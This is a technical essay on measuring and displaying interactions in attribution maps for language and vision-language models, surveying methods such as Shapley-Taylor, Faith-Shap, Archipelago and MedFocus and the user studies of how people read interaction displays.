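- Testing all pairs among the ten highest-scored regions takes only 56 runs. Leave-one-out effects are a poor basis for choosing the ten, because they are close to 0 for each copy of a repeated fact.
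- Pairs for which the estimator predicts a large interaction are useful for finding false predictions, but they cannot show which interactions it missed. Mixing them with random pairs covers both errors, as long as the average gives each pair a weight inversely proportional to its chance of selection.
- One can group the 50 regions into ten blocks of five, measure interactions between blocks in 56 runs, and then examine only the blocks that interact. Positive and negative interactions within a pair of blocks may cancel, so this can miss some.

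### Planting interactions with known answers

A real model's interactions have to be measured, but a tester can also construct cases where the interactions are known in advance. The easiest way is to keep the real attention features, replace the measured outputs with an artificial function of those features, such as a sum of scores plus pair terms, and train each head on the new outputs. If a head cannot recover the planted pair terms, its failure to find interactions in the real model is weak evidence that none exist. A purely additive function tests for false positives, because it contains no interactions.

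One can plant interactions in the input by writing documents about an invented company, so that the model cannot answer from memory. One version states the revenue twice, and another splits the information across two sentences that are both needed. The sentences should have similar lengths and positions in both versions, or a head might learn to recognise the layout. Four runs per document, with both sentences, only the first, only the second, and neither, confirm whether the model treats the sentences as an OR or an AND.

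In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) used data with a known structure to detect a failure that accuracy had not revealed. They tested explainers that select a few features and pass only those to a second network, which predicts the label. In one artificial dataset with 11 features, the label depends on the product $x_1 x_2$ if $x_{11}$ is negative, and on the squares of four other features otherwise. The feature $x_{11}$ therefore interacts with every other feature that affects the label.

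The explainer INVASE predicted the labels with an AUC of 0.803, slightly above the 0.782 of REAL-X, the explainer that Jethani and colleagues propose. But INVASE selected $x_{11}$ for only 41 per cent of the examples, while REAL-X always selected it. INVASE could omit $x_{11}$ because its selector had already used it to choose between the first and second groups of features, and that choice encoded whether $x_{11}$ was negative.

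### Explainers that encode the answer

The same method can transmit a whole label. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the explainer L2X reached 96.0 per cent accuracy while selecting one pixel per image, which is far too little to identify a digit. The selector, which receives the whole image, had classified the digit and encoded the label in the pixel's position. The second network was trained together with the selector and had learned to decode the label from that position.

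Jethani and colleagues prove that the optimal selector picks at most one feature when the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and training penalises each selected feature.

EVAL-X, a separate evaluator, can detect encoding because it is trained on random selections, which contain no code to learn. On the pixels L2X selected, EVAL-X was 11.4 per cent accurate, about as good as guessing among ten digits. For INVASE, accuracy fell from 93.1 per cent with the method's own predictor to 50.3 per cent with EVAL-X. For REAL-X, which trains its own predictor on random selections, it fell only from 93.8 to 86.7 per cent. The ROAR test, which retrains a model on the selected features, fails to detect encoding because the retrained model can also learn the code.

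An estimator can appear to have captured an interaction when it has only encoded the answer in its output. In the exclusive-or example, a selector could work out the answer from both regions and signal it by choosing region 1 for "right" and region 2 for "wrong". The second network would always be correct, although neither region alone determines the answer. Jethani and colleagues warn that amortised explainers can also encode the label when they output the coefficients of a linear model.

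AT2 and vStream are less prone to this problem because they have to predict how a model's output changes over random masks, and information about the answer does not help with that. The risk would return if someone trained a second network to predict the answer from the finished attribution maps and used its accuracy to measure faithfulness.

### Other ways to get a misleading result

Some measured interactions may reflect only the model's reaction to unnatural masked inputs. Jethani and colleagues avoid this problem by training EVAL-X on masked inputs. For a large language model, it is more practical to run the pair test with two kinds of ablation, such as blocking attention to sentences and replacing them with neutral ones. Interactions that appear under both are more credible.

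The best additive scores depend on the share of regions that the masks keep, so the tester should use several shares and refit the additive surrogate at each one. Otherwise, an interaction can look like estimation error. An estimator that has perfectly learned the best scores for one share will seem inaccurate at another, even though the best scores changed only because the regions interact.

A fair comparison between heads needs equal data and equal tuning effort. Even then, a larger head may have too little data, as vStream's MLPs might have had. Plotting each head's accuracy against training set size would show whether it was still improving as data was added.

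### A causal evaluation on chest X-rays

In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested 11 existing attribution methods on six open vision-language models. They used three datasets in which experts had drawn boxes around findings, and asked the models whether there was evidence of each finding.

An example was kept only if the model answered correctly and its answer flipped when RadEdit, an image editor for X-rays, removed the finding from the box. The answer also had to stay the same when RadEdit changed the area outside the box. This left 1,880 examples in which the models answered directly and 2,060 in which they reasoned first.

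Xiong and colleagues then compared each method's highlighted area with the expert's box using intersection over union (IoU), the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. Most methods produce a heatmap, so turning it into a box requires a threshold. The table shows averages for direct answers.

| Method | IoU with one fixed threshold | IoU with tuned thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Head (attention weights) | 14.0% | 25.3% |
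| Integrated Gradients | 13.2% | 26.4% |
| Occlusion (covers parts of the image) | 20.4% | 25.8% |
| MedFocus | 37.9% | no threshold |

Tuning nearly doubled two of the results and changed which of the three older methods came first, which shows how much unequal tuning can distort a comparison. MedFocus, the method Xiong and colleagues propose, remained well ahead. It divides the X-ray into 11 anatomical regions, blanks out the box around each one, and reports the region whose removal most lowers the probability of the answer. It takes its list of regions from ImaGenome, one of the three datasets, which may explain part of its large lead there (54.3 against 39.2 per cent for the next best method, with fixed thresholds). On VinDR-CXR, another of the datasets, it led by only 14.9 to 13.6 per cent.

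IoU measures faithfulness only indirectly, because a model may use only part of a box. In Kang and colleagues' comparison with object outlines on ImageNet images, vStream had a mean IoU of 0.27 and raw attention had 0.21. That gap is small given that their LDS values were 0.72 and 0.40.

The chest X-ray benchmark does not test for interactions either, and its checks remove many of them. If a correct answer counts as 1 and the box and its surroundings are treated as two regions, the checks require an output of 1 for the original image, 0 when the finding is removed from the box, and 1 when the surroundings are changed. The interaction is then 1 − 0 − 1 plus the output when both regions are changed, so it is 0 if the model also gets that last case wrong. An AND of the two regions fails the check on the surroundings, and an OR fails the check on the box.

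Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may exclude evidence such as the cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart relative to the chest. A model has to combine several parts of the image to use this ratio, so interactions are likely. The filter is also very selective. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, only 2.3 per cent of the direct-answer examples were both correct and grounded in the box.

Another audit of chest X-ray heatmaps, *Attention Without Grounding* (2026), uses three checks, one of which covers patches of the image and measures the effect. Every vision-language model it evaluates fails at least one check, while classifiers trained on chest X-rays pass all three. The audit's 256 runs per case are enough to cover each cell of a 16 × 16 grid once. Covering every pair of cells would take another 32,640 runs.

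MedFocus comes closer to a test of interactions, because it also blanks out some groups of regions together, such as both lungs. If $\Delta$ is the drop in log-probability after blanking out a region or group, the interaction of the two lungs is

$$I = \Delta_{\text{left}} + \Delta_{\text{right}} - \Delta_{\text{both}}$$

Xiong and colleagues use the drops only to find the region or group with the largest effect, and they count only the tokens whose probability falls. The formula would instead need the full drops, which come from the same runs.

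## What does a readable attribution map lose, and what does a faithful one cost?

An estimator that captures interactions predicts the model's output for any mask, but there are too many possible masks for a person to look at every prediction. An additive estimator's scores can be shown directly on the image. To make a non-additive estimator readable, its designer has to choose what to leave out, and the right choice depends on who will read the map and why.

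### Reading the estimator and reading its output

Kang, Han and colleagues warn that a non-linear head may make vStream less interpretable. The warning could apply to the estimator or to its output, and one can be interpretable when the other is not.

| Estimator | What an auditor of the tool can inspect | What a person checking an answer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Linear head | One coefficient per attention head | One number per region |
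| Per-region MLP | Tens of thousands of weights | One number per region |
| Pair terms computed as weighted sums of features | Coefficients | One number per region and one per pair |
| Pooled MLP | Tens of thousands of weights | A prediction for any mask, but no map |

Someone checking whether "15" came from the right bars of the sales chart looks only at the attribution map, which is displayed the same way if a per-region MLP replaces the weighted sum. Someone deciding whether to trust the tool on a new kind of document also needs to examine the estimator. With a weighted sum, they could see from a table of coefficients whether, for example, the scores depended mainly on heads that attend to the edges of every image.

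Coefficients are less transparent than they look. If two attention heads always attend to the same regions, coefficients of 5 and 0 produce the same scores as 0 and 5, so a coefficient of 0 does not prove that a head is irrelevant. People can also find it hard to predict what a linear model will do. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants edited texts and watched how a model's predictions and explanations changed, then predicted its output for new texts. They did only slightly better than guessing, and the explanations did not improve their predictions, even for a linear model that adds up one weight per word.

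An auditor can also compare the estimator's predictions with real ablations, which works equally well for an MLP. Losing a readable coefficient table therefore matters less than losing a readable output, because the person checking an answer has no substitute for one.

### Pair terms for repeated and complementary facts

The simplest way to get a map from a pooled MLP is to query it. Running the small network on 51 masks gives the leave-one-out effects of 50 regions, and averaging over many random orders gives Shapley values. Neither requires further runs of the large model. Both assign one number to each region, so they have the defects described earlier. For example, two copies of a fact get the same Shapley values as two facts that are both needed.

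Adding a pair term separates the two cases. Let the output be 1 if the model gives the right answer and 0 otherwise.

| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one fact | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Two facts that are both needed | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |

Each copy is enough by itself, and the −1 corrects for counting the same fact twice. When both facts are needed, neither has any effect alone, so all the credit goes to the pair. These numbers reproduce the output for all four masks.

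However, a reader who finds a negative link between two copies of a revenue figure might easily misread the minus sign to mean that they contradict each other. Tsang and colleagues illustrate this problem with a film review that contains the words "bad" and "awful". Suppose each word alone lowers the sentiment score by 2 and both together lower it by 3. The interaction is −3 + 2 + 2 = +1, so a display of interactions colours the pair as positive, although both words are negative. Tsang and colleagues conclude that the size of an interaction is useful for detecting which regions belong together but is a poor score to show people. They would instead show the pair's joint effect, −3.

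### Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap

With more than two regions, the interaction between two of them depends on which others are present, so a single pair term has to summarise many values. Let $I_{ij}(T)$ be the interaction of regions $i$ and $j$ when the regions in $T$ are kept and all others are ablated. Several *interaction indices* summarise these values in different ways.

The Shapley-Taylor index, from *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, gives each region its effect alone, $f(\text{only } i) - f(\text{none})$. For a pair, it puts all regions in a random order, measures the interaction with only those regions present that come before both $i$ and $j$, and averages over all orders:

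$$t_{ij} = \frac{2}{K} \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{I_{ij}(T)}{\binom{K-1}{|T|}}$$

Faith-Shap, by Tsai and colleagues, fits all the single and pair scores together. It minimises the surrogate's squared error over all masks, weighted as in Kernel SHAP, and requires the surrogate to be exact for the empty and the complete input. In both indices, the single and pair scores add up to the whole effect. With only two regions, both give the numbers in the table above.

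Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor differ when three or more regions interact. If an answer needs three regions, Faith-Shap gives each region −1/6 and each pair 1/2, as mentioned earlier, while Shapley-Taylor gives each region 0 and each pair 1/3.

| Regions kept | Measured output | Shapley-Taylor prediction | Faith-Shap prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0 | −0.17 |
| Two | 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

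Faith-Shap has half the total squared error of Shapley-Taylor, but its negative scores are hard to explain. The Shapley-Taylor score of 0 has a plain meaning that a reader can confirm by running the model twice.

Scores with a plain meaning can mislead too. Tsai and colleagues imagine eleven people working on a task. One person alone produces nothing. A group of $n \ge 2$ produces $n$ units, minus $p$ for every pair in the group, because some pairs do not cooperate. With $p = 0.2$, all eleven together produce 11 − 0.2 × 55 = 0 units, and every Shapley-Taylor score is 0, yet five of them would produce 3 units. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the 1 and −0.2 used to build the function. With $p = 0.1$, Shapley-Taylor gives the pairs the wrong sign. The whole group produces 5.5 units and the single scores are 0, so each of the 55 pairs receives +0.1, which wrongly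 suggests that people work better together.

Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor would also behave differently in an interactive display. When an answer needs three regions, each region's Faith-Shap score is 0.33 in a map without interactions, −0.17 when pairs are added, and 0 when the group of three is added. The Shapley-Taylor score drops from 0.33 to 0 when pairs are added and stays there. A user who switches on larger groups would therefore see every region change colour at each step under Faith-Shap, although the model has not changed.

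### Too many terms to read

Fifty regions have 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. An image with 128 regions, the top of vStream's usual range, has 8,128 pairs and 341,376 groups of three. Nobody reads a list that long, so any display of interactions must omit most of them.

Sparsity helps if a few terms account for most of the output. ProxySPEX needed about 200 terms to match its full set of trees, which saves a lot of computation but is still a long list for a person to read. A display could show only the five strongest terms, but their scores would no longer add up to the model's output, and the reader would need to know how much is missing.

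Grouping reduces the number of regions before any scoring starts. If 50 regions form ten groups, 45 pairs and 120 groups of three remain.

A group's score can be the sum of its members' scores or the result of ablating the group as a unit. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) adds up the members' scores, for instance over groups of genes. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) scores the set directly, because dividing importance among near-duplicates can obscure it. In the film question, where two sentences name the director and a third gives the birthplace, the Shapley values of the naming sentences add up to 0.33, against 0.67 for the birthplace. If the two naming sentences are treated as one region, the name and the birthplace receive 0.5 each, which correctly shows that both are equally necessary.

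### Archipelago's groups

Tsang and colleagues built a system, Archipelago, that finds groups automatically. For every pair of regions, it measures the interaction twice, once with all other regions kept and once with all others ablated, and averages the two squared values. It then takes the strongest pairs, three for a sentence or five for an X-ray, and merges those that overlap. Each resulting group receives one score, its effect alone:

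$$\phi(G) = f(\text{only } G) - f(\text{none})$$

This takes 2,552 runs for 50 regions. A trained non-additive estimator could supply the values instead, but its errors might carry over into the groups.

Measuring in two settings catches interactions that one setting would miss. In the film question, each naming sentence interacts with the birthplace sentence only when the other regions are ablated, and the two naming sentences interact with each other only when the birthplace sentence is kept. Archipelago therefore finds all three pairs and merges them into a single group of three sentences with a score of 1. The reader learns exactly which sentences the answer came from, but not that one of them could be deleted without any effect.

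Tsang and colleagues compared the highest and lowest tenth of each method's scores with human labels. For phrases in film reviews, Archipelago's scores correlated at 0.84 with the labelled sentiment, compared with 0.29 for Shapley-Taylor pairs. For image segments labelled by whether they showed the predicted object, the AUC was 0.92 for Archipelago, 0.79 for Integrated Gradients and 0.63 for Shapley-Taylor. This supports their argument against showing raw interactions. However, agreement with labels measures whether the scores look sensible to people, not whether they predict what the model does or whether a reader can use the groups.

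If features in different groups don't interact, a group-level attribution map keeps all the information about the effects of removing whole groups. *Shapley Sets* (2023) proves that the Shapley value of each such group equals the effect of that group on its own. The group's leave-one-out effect is also the same, so the map doesn't depend on which of these definitions it uses.

Softmax attention in a transformer makes nearly every region interact slightly with every other, so strictly separate groups would merge into one group containing the whole input, with a score that shows only that the input matters. Archipelago avoids this by keeping a fixed number of pairs, but the group borders then depend on that number. You et al. instead build a predictor that learns its groups during training and outputs a weighted sum of one contribution per group. The scores therefore match the prediction, but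 this method requires a new model and cannot explain an existing one.

### Opening up a single score

Another way to limit what the reader sees is to keep the ordinary map and show interactions only for a region that the reader selects. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, derive such a display from any method that gives one score per region. They recompute region $i$'s score with various other regions ablated and measure how much the presence of region $j$ changes it. If $\phi_i(S)$ is the score of $i$ when only the regions in $S$ are kept, the influence of $j$ on $i$ is

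$$\varphi_{j \to i} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{1}{(K-1)\binom{K-2}{|S|}} \bigl[\phi_i(S \cup \{i,j\}) - \phi_i(S \cup \{i\})\bigr]$$

The influence of $j$ on $i$ is the Shapley value of $j$ in a game whose payoff is the score of $i$. The influences on $i$, plus the score $i$ has when everything else is ablated, add up to its original score. The 2021 bar in the sales chart has a Shapley value of 1.5, which splits into 0.4 for the bar alone and 1.1 for the influence of the 2022 bar. With 50 regions, a reader who clicks on one would see 49 influences instead of 1,225 pairs.

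If the original scores are Shapley values, the two influences within a pair add up to its Shapley-Taylor interaction, here 1.1 + 1.1 = 2.2. With gradient-based scores, the two influences can differ. Baniecki and colleagues regard this as an advantage, but the difference may come from the attribution method. In their example $f = x_1 + x_1 x_2^2$, multiplying each input by its gradient at (1, 1) gives an influence of 1 from $x_2$ on $x_1$ and 2 from $x_1$ on $x_2$. Shapley values would divide this interaction equally, but here the second influence is larger because differentiating $x_2^2$ produces a factor of 2.

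They tested the method on image and text encoders with the four-photograph test used for FixLIP. The score is the share of the explanation that links each word to the photograph showing its object, and random explanations score 0.25.

| Method | CLIP, one object named | CLIP, four objects | MetaCLIP-2, one object | MetaCLIP-2, four objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
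| Attention with influences | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Grad-ECLIP with influences | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| FixLIP | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| exCLIP (second-order, by Möller and colleagues) | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

With four objects, maps without interactions cannot beat random explanations, so the comparison with FixLIP and exCLIP is more informative. Attention with influences matches or beats both. Baniecki and colleagues say it takes about as much computation as the original maps, because a caption has only a few words to ablate. As with FixLIP, this test does not measure how well the explanation predicts the model's output. They describe their language-model examples as a qualitative showcase and concede that second-order effects increase the "cognitive burden for the user".

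One could also apply the method to AT2 or vStream, but the large model would have to run again for each mask to produce new attention weights. Even then, the sign of an influence might not show whether two facts are redundant or complementary. In the earlier example of a fact stated twice, ablating one copy raises the other's attention weight from 0.4 to 0.67, so each copy has an influence of −0.27 on the other. Two complementary facts with the same weights would have the same influence on each other.

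### A short list with a guarantee

Instead of scoring features, an explanation can give a *sufficient set*, a list of features whose values fix the prediction whatever values the other features take. If the input contains two copies of a fact, a smallest sufficient set includes only one, whereas if the prediction needs two different facts, it includes both. The list is short and distinguishes the two cases, but it omits the second copy.

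In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study how hard it is to find the smallest such list with a mathematical guarantee. They focus on neural additive models, which are generalised additive models built from small networks. In the *any-order* version, a network can take a group of features as input, so the model can contain interactions, but they are still explicit in its structure.

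Without interactions, the search is easy. Each feature has a largest possible loss, the most that changing it could move the output towards the other class. One can leave out features from the smallest loss up, stopping before the total exceeds the model's margin. The number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of features. With interactions, the loss from leaving out one feature depends on which others are left out. Refaeli and colleagues prove that the search then becomes as hard as for an unrestricted neural network, even if each interaction involves at most a fixed number of features. In the worst case, the number of checks grows exponentially.

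They describe two ways around this. One works if the interactions are sparse and overlap little. The other uses a stricter definition of sufficiency, in which a shared feature may take a different value in each small network. Suppose two networks share $x_2$. Their outputs are −2 and 3 if $x_2 = 0$, and 3 and −2 if $x_2 = 1$. The total is 1 either way, so $x_2$ need not be on the list. Under the stricter definition, $x_2$ may be 0 in the first network and 1 in the second, which gives a total of −4, so $x_2$ must stay on the list. The list can be longer than necessary, but its guarantee still holds. On nine benchmarks, the lists were significantly smaller than those of standard methods, and the models were more accurate than additive models without interactions.

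In this case, interactions make the explanation computationally demanding but no harder to read. The guarantee, however, covers only models built in this form. An estimator with pair terms has this form, but a list derived from it would be guaranteed for the estimator, not for the language model it imitates.

*Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks* (Richman, Scognamiglio and Wüthrich, 2025) describes another model with visible interactions. The network adds up terms of at most two features each, and it predicted motor insurance claims better than earlier neural networks on a standard French dataset. Insurance tables suit this approach because each column keeps its meaning, so an analyst can study the interaction of a driver's age and location once and apply it to every customer. The 3rd and 17th regions of an image show different things in every picture, so the reader of an attribution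 map has to interpret their interaction again each time.

### Do people understand displays of interactions?

Lay readers find even one interaction difficult. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of how non-experts use explanations, only a few participants could correctly read a heatmap of two features, such as age and body weight in a diabetes prediction. Participants wanted to choose which pairs to see, and *EUCA* suggests that systems point out the significant ones.

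Experts do better. In *FINCH*, Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke (2025) tested a tool that shows interactions one step at a time. In a bicycle rental example, it first draws the predicted rentals for each hour of the day. It then redraws the curve using only weekends, then only weekends in winter, so the user sees how each condition changes the effect of the hour. All five machine-learning experts in the study learned to use these curves, some with help, and they gave the tool a usability score of 82 out of 100. An optional view, the closest to a display of single and pair terms, separated the effect of a new feature into its own part and its interaction with the earlier ones. All five struggled with this view, and only three eventually felt that they understood it.

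Five people are too few for firm conclusions, and people's sense that they understand a display is weak evidence that they do. A stronger test is to have people predict the model's behavior. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes *forward simulation*, predicting the output from an input and its explanation, from *counterfactual simulation*, predicting how the output changes when the input changes. Counterfactual simulation is the natural test for interactions, because a reader who understands the map should be able to predict the effect of removing one copy of a fact or both.

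*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) reports both kinds of test with human participants. LIME, which is additive, helped them predict the outputs of a classifier on tabular data. A composite display that combined several kinds of explanation received some of the highest quality ratings but did not clearly help with prediction. In general, the ratings also did not indicate which explanations were useful for counterfactual simulation. This is the best evidence that a richer display may increase trust without improving understanding. Kleinau and colleagues also cite earlier work in which even a meaningless explanation raised trust.

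The details of a display also affect what people learn from it. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) asked people about words that a classifier used in an unexpected way. Without extra help, participants judged the direction of a word's effect correctly half the time, no better than guessing. Most of the added displays improved their accuracy significantly. Displays with concrete examples or patterns also made participants more likely to describe valid situations in which the word would have that effect.

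Automated tests give more favourable results for interactions. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared scores for single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of longer text spans. The tasks were to decide whether one sentence follows from another and whether evidence supports a claim. In place of human readers, they trained a second model to predict the first model's output with the help of the explanations, using the same number of tokens for each kind of explanation. Pairs of spans improved its predictions most. They also measured complexity by how evenly the scores are spread, since an explanation is easier to take in if a few items dominate. By this measure, pairs of spans and single tokens were simpler than pairs of tokens. A link between two phrases may therefore be easier to read than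 many links between words, but the second model's improvement is only a rough guide to how well people would use these explanations.

These studies used tables and short texts, so they do not show how people would interpret interactions between regions of an image. The 2021 survey *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* calls for better ways to show interactions among many features and for more advanced user studies.

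### Does the trade-off depend on the display?

The case against the simple map is strongest when someone acts on it. Suppose a developer wants a model to stop repeating a phone number that appears twice in a document. The Shapley map gives each copy half the credit, so the developer deletes one and expects a partial effect, but the model repeats the number as before. A pair term of −1 would have prevented the mistake only if the developer understood it, and the expert study by Kleinau and colleagues suggests that many developers would not.

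Some conflict between readability and faithfulness is unavoidable, because one number per region cannot describe every function of the mask, and for a fixed set of regions, adding terms to a best fit never makes it less accurate. But the number of terms needed depends on the regions. In the film question, treating the three sentences separately requires two pair terms of +1 and a three-way term of −1. If the two naming sentences are merged into one region, a single pair term is enough. The simpler map can no longer show what happens when only one naming sentence is removed, but many readers will never need to know that. vStream groups regions by visual similarity, which may not match how they affect the answer. Regions formed from measured interactions might make the map more faithful without adding more numbers.

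The readability of a faithful explanation also depends on its form. Suppose any two of five sentences are enough for an answer. Written as a sum of joint terms, this takes ten pairs with a score of +1, ten groups of three with −2, five groups of four with +3, and one group of five with −4. The sentence "any two of these five are enough" conveys the same information in a form anyone can read. Real outputs rarely follow such a simple rule, but a good approximation in words may still be more useful than an exact list of 26 terms.

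Finally, a display with a non-additive estimator could let the user switch off one region and see the scores of the others change at once. Switching off one copy of a repeated fact would raise the leave-one-out effect of the other from 0 to 1, which shows the redundancy without a negative link to interpret. The experts who tested FINCH often changed feature values unprompted to see what happened. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, similar freedom to edit did not help people predict the model's output on new texts, but that is a harder task than finding out what one answer depends on. A poor estimator would also make the display misleading. An additive one, for example, would leave the other scores unchanged after every click, and the user would wrongly conclude that the regions do not interact.
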